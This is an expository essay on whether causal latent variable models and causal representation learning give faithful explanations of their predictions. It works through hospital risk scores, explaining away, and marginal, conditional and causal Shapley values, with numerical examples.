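# Whether causal latent variable models give faithful explanations of their predictions

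## How causal latent variable models make predictions, and why they are said to explain them

A causal latent variable model uses a few hidden quantities to account for a large set of measurements, and specifies which of them cause which. These quantities are latent, meaning that they are inferred from other data instead of measured directly, as a psychologist infers ability from test scores or a doctor infers the severity of a disease from blood results. Factor analysis, the linear predecessor of these models, dates from the early twentieth century. Newer versions use neural networks instead of linear equations, so they can start from raw data such as images, heart traces or whole hospital records. The field that develops them is called causal representation learning.

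Much of the interest in causal latent variable models comes from institutions that usually have to give reasons for their predictions, such as hospitals that score patients for their risk of dying and banks that score borrowers. Advocates say that these models provide the reason along with the prediction. For example, the reason might be that a patient's risk is high because inflammation is high and has damaged the kidneys. That explanation could be medically sound and still be a poor description of how the model computed the risk. Whether it describes the computation well depends largely on how the parts of the model fit together.

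### From blood tests to a risk score

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will die within thirty days. For each patient it has a panel of blood tests, $x$: C-reactive protein and white-cell count, which rise with inflammation, and creatinine and urea, which build up in the blood when the kidneys filter badly. A causal latent variable model of these patients could have two latent variables, inflammation ($z_1$) and kidney function ($z_2$), with an arrow from inflammation to kidney function because severe inflammation can injure the kidneys. Each latent variable takes its value from its direct causes (its parents, in the jargon) and from a noise term of its own:

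$$z_i = f_i(\text{parents of } z_i,\ \varepsilon_i)$$

Inflammation has no parents in this model, so $z_1 = f_1(\varepsilon_1)$, while $z_2 = f_2(z_1, \varepsilon_2)$. Equations of this kind, with independent noise terms, make up a structural causal model, and the arrows between the latent variables form the latent graph. The blood results then come from the latent variables through a mixing function $g$, which nobody knows in advance:

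$$x = g(z)$$

Most versions add some measurement noise. The general idea is old in medicine. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) cites a 1991 model as an example of treating diseases as hidden variables that generate symptoms and test results.

A rule about interventions makes the equations causal rather than just a compact way to write down correlations. Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, a review for statisticians, compare this to deleting the arrows that point into the variable. If a drug lowers inflammation to some level, $f_2$ still holds, so kidney function responds. If a treatment sets kidney function directly, inflammation no longer affects kidney function and stays where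 it was.

All of this describes how patients produce blood results. Prediction runs the other way. The computer has $x$ and does not have $z$, so it needs an encoder $e$, usually a neural network, to estimate the latent variables, and a prediction head $h$ to turn the estimates into a risk:

$$\hat z = e(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat z)$$

The predictor is the whole computation from $x$ to $\hat y$. Substituting one equation into the other gives $\hat y = h(e(x))$, which contains neither the functions $f_i$ nor the arrows. The encoder, the latent graph and the prediction head are separate objects. All three have to be learned, and any one can be learned correctly even if another is not.

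Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, make the separation easy to see. They write the training objectives of the field as a sum of two terms, which for the hospital model would be

$$\min_{e,\,h}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(h(e(x)),\, y) + \lambda\,\Omega(e(x), x)\,\big]$$

The task term $L$ penalises bad predictions, or errors in another task such as reconstructing $x$. The constraint term $\Omega$ penalises latent variables that do not fit a causal structure, for instance by adding up the strengths of the estimated arrows so that training favours graphs with few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The head appears only in the task term, and the causal structure appears only in the constraint term. The terms still affect each other because they share an encoder. On CausalVerse, a benchmark for these methods,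 Li, Sun and colleagues found that how well a causal constraint worked depended strongly on the task they paired it with. But neither term rewards the head for combining the latent variables in the way the arrows connect them.

Accurate prediction also doesn't require a graph. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two questions about heart failure. An ordinary statistical model can answer "What is the probability of heart failure given these diagnostic measurements?" if it has enough data from the same kind of patients. Answering "How would that probability change if we convinced the patient to exercise?" requires a causal model. A hospital risk score answers the first question, so its prediction may not depend on a graph learned alongside it.

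### Latent variables with and without names

In many causal latent variable models, researchers name the latent variables only after training. Training on the blood panels, often with extra information such as dates or the hospital they came from, produces a column of numbers for each latent variable. Researchers usually name a column by looking at which measurements move with it. If C-reactive protein and white-cell count both depend on the first column, $z_1$, and on nothing else, "inflammation" is a reasonable guess. Similarly, biologists may interpret genes that switch on together as one biological process.

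The designer of a concept bottleneck model names the latent variables before training. For example, doctors label a set of training patients for inflammation and kidney function, the encoder learns to reproduce those labels, and the head predicts the outcome from the reproduced values. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) uses a bottleneck of economically meaningful concepts. It reports a trade-off between using the concepts and accuracy at short forecast horizons, while at annual horizons the concepts seemed to improve accuracy. Models of this type often have no causal arrows between the concepts, though a designer can add them.

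Advocates claim interpretability in much the same words for unlabelled latent variables and for named concepts, but the two have different weaknesses. The name of an unlabelled variable is an interpretation that someone attaches after training, whereas training ties a named concept's variable to its name, though the variable may also carry other information. Moran and Aragam acknowledge that even when a model is identifiable (the data and assumptions determine its latent variables, up to harmless changes such as relabelling), its factors may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Their example is principal component analysis, a standard method whose factors are well defined but often lack a clear interpretation. They propose adding concept labels or similar annotations, which makes unlabelled models somewhat more like named ones. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025)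 describes interpretability as an "acute" challenge when the causal structure is among abstract latent variables, because it is unclear which measurements each one corresponds to.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Interpretability has no settled definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticizes the many papers that "proclaim interpretability axiomatically", and separates transparency (how the model works) from post-hoc explanation (what else one can learn from it). "Faithful" is a more useful word for claims about the reasons behind a prediction. An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what the predictor's output depends on and how that output would change if those things changed, and plausible if it convinces people.

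Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language-processing systems. Their example is a judge who sees a predicted risk of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge will act on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision process, and that persuading them the decision is correct is a different goal, even when it is correct.

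An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Lipton cites a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowered the score" is a faithful explanation of that prediction, but it sounds absurd. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful matter more for causal models. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in another way. For example, the hospital's patient may really be dying of a kidney injury caused by inflammation, while the risk score came from some other pattern in the blood panel.

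So a doctor's approval of the explanation is weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should have no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Usefulness is no better as a test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them off the wrong answers, but the highlights would describe nothing about how the model works.

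They apply the same standard to models said to need no separate explanation, writing that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Every explanation simplifies, so somebody can always find an input where it fails, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring this an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

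Readable internal variables do not solve this problem either. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines language models that do intermediate reasoning in hidden numerical states, and warns that "a direction can be readable without being causal". For example, someone may be able to decode kidney function from a predictor's internal numbers even though changing the part that encodes it would not change the output.

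Causal discovery, which infers causal graphs from data, has an unrelated condition that is also called faithfulness. A probability distribution is faithful to a graph if the graph implies every independence in the distribution. Zhang and colleagues write this as $\mathcal{I}(p) \subseteq \mathcal{I}(G)$, where $\mathcal{I}(p)$ is the set of independences that hold in the distribution $p$ and $\mathcal{I}(G)$ is the set implied by the graph $G$. (The reverse inclusion is the Markov condition.) Faithfulness fails when effects along different paths cancel exactly. Suppose one unit of inflammation lowers kidney function by 0.5, and a third latent variable, fluid balance, rises by 1 for each unit of inflammation and by 2 for each unit of kidney function. Each unit of inflammation then changes fluid balance by 1 directly and by −1 through kidney function, so inflammation and fluid balance are independent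 in the distribution even though arrows connect them in the graph.

That definition does not involve a predictor. In *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) assume a latent distribution "faithful to its latent DAG" (a DAG is a graph of arrows with no loops). This assumption is only about how the data were generated, so the word "faithful" in a paper on latent graphs does not by itself imply that a model's explanations are faithful.

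### The claim in its makers' words

Researchers sought predictors that are both causal and interpretable before most causal latent variable models existed. In *Causal Regularization*, Bahadori, Chalupka and colleagues (2017) aimed for healthcare models that are accurate and "also causally interpretable". Their inputs were mostly observed codes from patient records, and they used no latent graph. A separate classifier estimated the probability $c_i$ that each code does not cause the outcome. Training then added the penalty $\lambda \sum_i c_i |w_i|$, which shrinks the weights $w_i$ of codes that are unlikely to be causes. They applied the method to heart failure with 17,081 variables and had a clinical expert review the findings blind.

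In the linear version of that model, the predictor multiplies each variable by a weight, so reporting the weight is a faithful explanation almost by definition. The penalty also pushes the weight towards reflecting causes in patients, so people understandably came to think of causal and interpretable as one property. But when a neural encoder computes the variables from the record, the weights are no longer enough to explain the prediction, because how the encoder computed the variables also needs explaining.

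*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey by Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, gives nearly the same phrase a different meaning. Its "causal interpretable models" are used to answer what-if questions about the model itself, such as whether a system would still have rejected a loan application if the applicant's race or gender had been different. The survey classifies methods that learn separate latent variables without a causal graph as inherently interpretable because, in face images, the learned variables tracked things like hairstyle and emotion.

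A year later, Schölkopf and colleagues defined the aim of causal representation learning as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. They justify this aim mainly by robustness and transfer to new problems. In their comparison of model types, they mark structural causal models "yes" for predicting under interventions and for answering counterfactual questions, but put a question mark under "obtain physical insight".

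Later authors have been less guarded. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, a position paper by Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), states that explainability "comes pre-packaged with the causal framework" and that causal models offer "inherently interpretable structures" by quantifying how much each input contributes to the output. It acknowledges that experts' graphs can be subjective and that algorithms that find graphs from data are sensitive to noise. Both difficulties concern whether the graph is true of the world. But even when the graph is true, the causal framework does not guarantee that a predictor uses it.

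Moran and Aragam are concerned that post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful to what the original model computes, so they think it would be better to build interpretable models from the ground up. They use "interpretability" to mean sparse structure, together with a causal graph that lets a reader think of the latent factors in terms of interventions. These features make the latent factors easier to interpret, but they don't show that a prediction head attached to those factors is interpretable too. The popular version of the claim goes beyond its best statement by extending interpretability from the latent variables to the predictions.

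Applied papers often treat causal factors as explanations of a model's predictions. *CARE-ECG* (2026), which describes a system for reading electrocardiograms, presents the system's latent factors as "interpretable intermediates" on the way to a diagnosis. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (2025) suggests that agreement between a predictor's most important features and the variables with the highest causal strengths may help to explain opaque models. But the causal strengths describe patients, not the predictor, and the two rankings could agree for reasons unrelated to how the predictor works. In finance, *FinInvest-GTCN* (2026) does intervene on the predictor. It removes the part of the model's internal representation aligned with a factor, such as a regulatory event, then recomputes the forecast return, and it holds that the resulting attributions together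 "explain" the whole prediction.

Some researchers in the same field claim much less. Li, Cai and colleagues say their method could give "more structured explanations" in economics, finance and health care, but that in sensitive applications people should treat a recovered graph as "exploratory evidence rather than definitive causal knowledge". Their example takes 14 American economic series, grouped in advance into four factors, and recovers a graph that links interest rates to credit conditions and exchange rates, and links those in turn to the stock market. The graph is a hypothesis about the economy, and the method makes no forecast for it to explain. Zhang and colleagues write that neural versions of causal representation learning "remain black boxes with limited interpretability", and give this as a reason to work with discrete latent variables. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards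 Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, favours combining causal graphs with transparent equations, but warns that a transparent model is not necessarily causal, and that in practical applications nobody can confirm that a causal graph is exactly correct.

### The claim as an argument

Spelled out, the claim that such a model explains its predictions needs something like four premises:

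1. Training recovers the latent variables and the latent graph that generated the data.
2. Each latent variable means what its name says.
3. The prediction depends on the input only through those latent variables.
4. The predictor computes its output along the edges of the graph.

If all four premises hold, "the risk is high because inflammation is high and has damaged the kidneys" is true of both the patient and the computation. Each premise can fail separately, and each failure undermines the explanation in a different way.

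Suppose premise 1 fails because dehydration causes both the inflammation and the kidney trouble, and there is no arrow between them. Treating the inflammation would then not protect the kidneys. The explanation could still be faithful, because a program that computes its kidney estimate from its inflammation estimate does so whether or not bodies work that way. Recovering the true graph bears on what researchers call causal reliability, which is how well a model's decision structure agrees with the world. Causal transparency is whether a user can see the decision structure itself. Premise 1 is also demanding because recovery has two stages. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), one must settle which latent variables the observations can distinguish before asking which of them causes which. Li, Sun and colleagues observe that theoretical work in causal representation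 learning has concentrated on recovery, especially on identifiability. That work is worthwhile for anyone who wants to act on the graph, but a proof about the latent variables behind the data does not show what a particular head does with its estimates of them.

When the names are wrong (premise 2), an explanation can still correctly identify which column the predictor depends on, but it misdescribes what that column represents. For example, creatinine depends on muscle mass as well as on the kidneys, so a column that everyone calls kidney function might partly track how muscular a patient is. A doctor who reads "poor kidney function" will then order the wrong tests, and cannot notice the mistake from the explanation alone.

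Premise 3 fails openly in designs that give the head a shortcut to the raw record. It can also fail less visibly when the prediction is a function of the latent estimates alone, $\hat y = h(\hat z)$, because a flexible network produces $\hat z$, which need not contain only what $z$ contains. For example, if blood samples from sicker patients go to a different laboratory, and its machines leave a slight signature in the results, the encoder can include that signature in the number labelled inflammation. This is called leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the prediction through a latent variable without being part of that variable's stated meaning. The explanation then lists real influences on the prediction but omits the leaked information, which may have decided the case.

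If only premise 4 fails, the explanation still lists the correct variables, but the arrows between them describe nothing in the predictor. This failure is probably the easiest to overlook, because ordinary prediction doesn't require a model to use the arrows. Zapata Gonzalez notes that when every predictor variable is available and only the target is missing, the target can be predicted from its direct causes, without propagating values through the whole graph. A model with an encoder is in a similar position because it estimates all its latent variables at once from the blood panel.

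An invented example shows the difference. Suppose kidney function falls by 0.5 for each unit of inflammation, and the head computes a risk score of $\hat z_1 - 2\hat z_2$, where $\hat z_1$ is the inflammation estimate and $\hat z_2$ is the kidney function estimate. A patient with inflammation 2 and kidney function −1.5 scores $2 + 3 = 5$. If a drug lowers the patient's inflammation to 1, kidney function recovers to −1, and a new blood panel gives a score of $1 + 2 = 3$, two points lower, as the graph implies. But if an engineer instead overwrites the predictor's inflammation estimate with 1, the kidney estimate stays at −1.5 and the score is $1 + 3 = 4$, only one point lower. The drop is smaller because the predictor doesn't use the graph to compute its score, so changing its inflammation estimate doesn't change its kidney estimate.

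## The causal structure of the world and the causal structure of a predictor

In that example the drug changed the patient, while the engineer changed a number inside a program. A true causal graph of the patient describes the program only if the program works the same way. Their causal structures can differ even when the program is a predictor with two inputs and no latent variables, and the reason is easiest to see in that case.

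### The outcome and the prediction are different variables

Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction*, put the outcome $Y$ and the prediction $\hat Y$ on the same graph as separate variables. $Y$ has its causes and effects in the world. Every input to the predictor is a cause of $\hat Y$, whatever its relation to $Y$. Good predictors usually use effects of the outcome as well as its causes, as a doctor does when inferring an infection from a fever. Those effects of $Y$ are then causes of $\hat Y$.

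Let $Z_1$ be a person's exposure to a virus, $Y$ the severity of the infection and $Z_2$ the fever, each measured as a deviation from its average:

$$Z_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = Z_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad Z_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2$$

The three noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. Someone who knows only the exposure should guess that severity equals $Z_1$, and the error of that guess has variance 1. The fever is another reading of severity with an error of the same size, so the best predictor averages the two:

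$$\hat Y = 0.5\,Z_1 + 0.5\,Z_2$$

| Change | Effect on $Y$ | Effect on $\hat Y$, other input fixed | Effect on $\hat Y$, change spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise exposure $Z_1$ by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Raise fever $Z_2$ by 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A patient would use the column for $Y$ to see what would make them sicker. More exposure will, but a hot bath that raises the temperature reading will not. The next column shows how the program uses its inputs, which an auditor could check by editing one entry in the record and running the program again. A forecaster would use the last column to predict the score after the exposure changes in the world and the clinic takes all the measurements again. In that case, exposure changes the prediction by 0.5 directly and by another 0.5 through the infection and the fever.

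All of these numbers are correct, but using one to answer the wrong question leads to mistakes. The 0.5 for fever is true of the program, but it doesn't mean that cooling the patient down would treat the infection.

Blöbaum and Shimizu note that the effects on $\hat Y$ and $Y$ differ unless the predictor's inputs are exactly the direct causes of $Y$. Meeting that condition in the example would mean dropping the fever and predicting $\hat Y = Z_1$. The effects would then match, but the error variance would rise from 0.5 to 1. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so the trained predictor will keep using the fever as an input.

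They also measured what goes wrong when people ignore how a change spreads. They generated 1,000 random graphs of about 70 variables each, trained a classifier on data from each one, and worked out what value to give one variable so that new cases would fall into a chosen class. When they solved for that value using the classifier's equation alone, only about 68% of the new cases landed in the chosen class, even when they aimed far past the threshold. When they carried the change through the graph, they could push the share as high as they liked. On real data about cars, the graph-based method suggested eight cylinders for a car that does 15 miles per gallon and four for one that does 30, whereas the equation alone suggested negative or absurdly large numbers of cylinders. (They did not modify any cars, so this only checks that the suggestions make sense.)

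### Inference runs against the arrows

Choosing a latent variable model's inputs carefully doesn't avoid this problem, because the encoder has to work backwards from the measurements to the latent variables. This also creates connections that aren't in the graph.

Take two independent diseases, A and B, each present in 10% of patients. Either one always produces a certain symptom, and nothing else does. The probability of the symptom is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so for a patient who has it,

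$$P(A \mid \text{symptom}) = \frac{0.1}{0.19} \approx 0.526$$

and the same holds for B. If a test then shows that the patient has B, the symptom is accounted for, and the probability of A goes back to 0.1. If the test rules B out, A must be present. A good predictor of A therefore has to use the test for B, even though neither disease affects the other and no arrow connects them. Statisticians call this explaining away.

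A program could still do the calculation by passing numbers along the edges of the graph, from the symptom up to the diseases and between the diseases through the symptom. So the graph can organise the computation, but the dependences in the predictor won't match the arrows. The encoder in the hospital model has to do the same kind of calculation wherever two latent variables affect one blood test.

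Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how strange the resulting explanations can look. In their example a patient has eaten breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose $G$ depends on carbohydrate intake $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) and on noise:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

With their settings (15% of patients have diabetes, and $U$ has a standard deviation of 10), the log-odds of diabetes are about $0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109)$. A glucose reading of 125 gives a probability of about 96% if carbohydrate intake was 20, and about 3% if it was 60. A bigger breakfast lowers the predicted risk because it explains the high reading. Standard attribution methods therefore give carbohydrates a negative influence, which a reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. In a second, more complex simulation, a high body mass index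 got a negative influence even though it raised the simulated patients' risk of diabetes.

Martin and Haufe regard these attributions as spurious, and propose a measure that gives breakfast no importance and counts its information towards glucose instead. Zero is the right attribution for someone studying what is associated with diabetes. But the predictor does use breakfast, and a patient who lies about it will get a different score. An auditor would want to know that, so the negative attribution is better for an audit.

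### Causal reliability, causal transparency and semantic transparency

Several terms distinguish questions about the world's causal structure from questions about the predictor's. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) aims for causal reliability, which means that a model's decision process is consistent with the causal mechanisms in the world. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero et al., 2024) aims for causal transparency. The test is whether users can answer questions about the model's own inference, such as what happens to the output if they fix a feature at some value, or what the output would have been if the feature had been different. The paper also defines semantic transparency, which means that the model works with features that experts in the field find meaningful.

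A model can have any of these properties without the others. Dominici and colleagues imagine a model that predicts smoking from lung cancer, and heart attacks from smoking. The model is causally unreliable because smoking causes lung cancer, not the other way round, but it may still predict well because lung cancer is good evidence of smoking. It is also semantically transparent, because its variables have plain names, and causally transparent, because a user can work out exactly what it will do if someone changes the entry for lung cancer.

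De Felice and colleagues give the example of a concept bottleneck model that attributes a lung cancer diagnosis to the concepts "cough" and "smoker". Someone might conclude that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer. The paper blames this mistake on the usual design of these models, which treats every concept as a direct cause of the target. Blöbaum and Shimizu's graph helps clarify "the target", which can mean either the prediction or the cancer itself. The cough does not cause the cancer, but it is a direct cause of the prediction, so an explanation of the prediction that left it out would be unfaithful. The model's explanation is wrong only if the reader takes it as a claim about the cancer.

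A model can also be reliable without being transparent. A large neural network could take in only the real causes of heart attacks and combine them much as the body does, but in a way that nobody can follow. A short formula over unnamed columns of numbers would be causally transparent but not semantically transparent, since a user could calculate the result of changing column 7 without knowing what column 7 stands for. Many unlabelled latent variable models with a simple prediction head are like this.

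Causal transparency is the property most closely tied to faithful explanation, because it concerns what the predictor's output depends on. Dominici and colleagues build models that impose a graph on the computation, as do De Felice and colleagues, but a graph imposed for transparency need not match the causal structure of the world. De Felice and colleagues criticise Dominici and colleagues' approach on this ground, saying it captures associations rather than causal relations. Even if they are right, their criticism concerns reliability, and the way the model reaches its answers could still be fully transparent.

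### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued most directly about which structure an explanation should follow in the case of Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning they divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. With two inputs, the share of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[v(1) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12\,[v(1,2) - v(2)]$$

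where $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The formula averages what input 1 adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. The dispute is about $v$, since a predictor needs a value for every input and somebody has to decide what the unknown ones should be. For a predictor $f$ there are three main options:

- Marginal: draw the unknown inputs from the whole population, ignoring the known ones.
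- Conditional: draw them from people who share the known values, so that $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- Causal: draw them from the world as it would be if someone had set the known values by intervention, so that $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$.

The vocabulary is a trap, because many papers call the marginal version "interventional", meaning an intervention on the program's inputs.

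Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the best case for the marginal version. They treat a real person's features and the algorithm's inputs as separate variables, so changing an input intervenes on the algorithm without affecting the person or the other inputs. The only causal knowledge this requires is that inputs cause outputs. Their example is a predictor $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input, applied to two yes-or-no features that always have the same value. When both equal 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The conditional version attributes half of that 0.5 to the ignored input, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, while the marginal version attributes none of it. If $x_2$ were an applicant's sex, the conditional version would wrongly suggest that a bank's program used it.

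Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, argue that explanations should follow the causes in the world. They trained a model to predict bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from season, weather and the long-term trend. For an October day and a December day in 2012, both about 13 °C, the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal values give nearly the same explanation for both predictions, mostly temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December, and the causal values reflect this by giving part of the credit to the season, which affects the temperature. Heskes and colleagues point out that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal, and that marginal values leave out root causes, such as a genetic marker, that work entirely through other variables. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes a method that can go further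 and credit causes before their effects. It contrasts this aim with that of Janzing and colleagues, who treat the prediction process itself as the causal system.

The virus example shows how much the answers can differ. For a patient whose exposure and fever are both 1, the prediction is 1 and the average is 0. The last row of the table uses a variant called do-Shapley, with the real outcome $Y$ in place of the prediction. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) proposes this kind of explanation for both natural processes and trained models.

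| Version | Exposure | Fever | What the shares describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.50 | How the program uses its inputs |
| Conditional | 0.67 | 0.33 | What each value reveals about the prediction |
| Causal | 0.75 | 0.25 | How the prediction moves as changes spread through the world |
| do-Shapley on $Y$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | What affects the infection |

A method described as causal may explain either the outcome in the world or the prediction $\hat Y$. Causal Shapley values use a graph of the world but explain $\hat Y$, so they still give the fever a quarter of the credit, although changing the fever does nothing to the infection. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) has a similar case, a chain of three variables in which the middle one is the target. The causal version gives the last variable, which is an effect of the target, 0.125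 of a total of 0.5, compared with about 0.19 for the ordinary version. Martin and Haufe find that causal Shapley values still credit breakfast with lowering the risk of diabetes, while do-Shapley gives no credit to anything in that example, not even the glucose reading.

The causal versions also need information that marginal values don't. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for these calculations, the user has to supply at least a partial causal order of the features and, for causal Shapley values, specify which groups of features share a hidden common cause. If the user gets this wrong, the shares will be wrong too.

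Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that explainable AI lacks consensus because researchers have neglected the causal model that would supply the right answers. He sorts questions by what they are about. Questions about bias in the environment concern the world's causal model, questions about a predictor's weights concern the predictor's own causal model, and questions such as how to reverse a loan rejection concern the individual decision. This sorting is useful, but he also offers a theorem that the true causal model of the data-generating process is enough to answer all of them. For questions about the predictor, that can be true only if the causal model includes the predictor, because engineers can train many different predictors on the same data, and a model of how the data arose can't distinguish between them.

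### Which explanation suits which purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the dispute its name in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and argued that the answer depends on the application, which seems right. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach a similar view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. They write that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is "usually ill-posed", and that marginal and conditional values agree only when the features are independent. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which calculates both kinds of value for a tool that checks models for unequal treatment, still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

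An auditor wants to know what the program does, so the explanation should be true to the model. Chen and colleagues tested this by training a linear model to predict loan default, ranking each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and then setting the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weaker evidence for marginal values than it looks, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average. The argument from unused inputs is stronger support for them.

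The marginal version faces two serious objections. First, it mixes values from different people, so it might combine one patient's creatinine with another's urea and run the predictor on a blood panel that no patient would have. The predictor does produce that output, but the output may be a poor guide to how it treats real patients. Second, an auditor may care about features that the predictor never sees. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on data from 25,535 Americans and left out body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some credit, because the model used features correlated with it. They suggest that this could expose a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute. This would show that the score tracks the attribute, but not that the model uses it, and they acknowledge that a simpler check of correlations can also find such proxies.

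**Advising a patient or a borrower.** König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, consider a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Since the model looks at symptoms, a visitor could get in by taking cough drops. That changes $\hat Y$ and leaves $Y$ as it was. The usual methods of advice can recommend this sort of thing. Counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision. Causal recourse also takes into account how the inputs affect one another, but its goal is still to change the decision. König and colleagues instead look for the cheapest action $a$ that makes a real improvement likely enough:

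$$P(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x^{\text{pre}}) \ge \bar\gamma$$

Here $Y = 1$ is the good outcome, $x^{\text{pre}}$ is the information the model had about the person beforehand, and $\bar\gamma$ is the required probability. Only actions on causes of $Y$ can qualify.

König and colleagues argue that becoming more creditworthy matters even to borrowers who just want the money, because advice takes time to follow and the lender may have changed its model by then. Real improvement should satisfy any accurate model, whereas a lender that promises to honour cosmetic changes commits itself to misclassifying people. The case is clearer for patients, since nobody wants a lower risk score without a lower risk. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) makes the same distinction for job applicants, between advice that changes the prediction and advice that helps someone become qualified.

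But König and colleagues say that when someone wants to contest a decision, the explanation should be true to the model rather than to the underlying process, because that person needs the model's actual rationale. A rejected borrower might reasonably ask for both the real reasons for the rejection and advice about what would help, and the two may have little in common.

Work on credit scoring can blur this distinction. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024) explain a classifier of the credit ratings assigned by a Japanese regional bank, using a causal graph estimated from data. They observe that if a feature is an effect of the target, changing the feature does not change the target, so its explanatory score is zero. They therefore propose assuming, among other things, that the target causes none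 of the features. This assumption is safe for a predicted rating, because no input depends on the prediction, but doubtful for a company's actual financial health, since a company in trouble may borrow more or pay its suppliers late. Changing those features would change the prediction even if it did not improve the company's health.

Zapata Gonzalez calls changing one variable while holding its effects fixed an invalid what-if analysis. He is right when the analysis is used to give advice, but it is the calculation an audit of the predictor needs.

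A scientist may use a predictor only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model designed to keep only a few genes. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than marginal values did, because they spread credit across correlated genes instead of giving it all to the genes the model kept. A different linear model, which spreads its weights across correlated genes during training, did about as well with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional values took six hours of preparation. But in this simulation the 40 genes caused the response, and no gene was an effect of it. In real data some genes may respond to the disease, and spreading credit by correlation would give those genes credit too.

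Adding a variable to a model can improve its predictions while making its estimate of a causal effect worse. In the virus example, a regression of severity on exposure alone gives exposure a coefficient of 1, which is its true effect. Adding fever as a predictor halves the variance of the error but cuts the coefficient to 0.5. Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*, tested the general point by fitting about 1.7 million statistical models to 28,800 simulated datasets. They concluded that the model that predicts best can safely be taken as the one that explains best only if the candidates are already sufficiently consistent with the true causal structure.

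### The same choice among latent variables

Chen and colleagues hoped that researchers could end the dispute by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, since marginal and conditional values would then agree. The latent variables in causal latent variable models are usually not independent. In the hospital model, for example, inflammation affects kidney function. So although these models seem like a natural way to do the rewriting, they usually don't supply the independent factors it needs.

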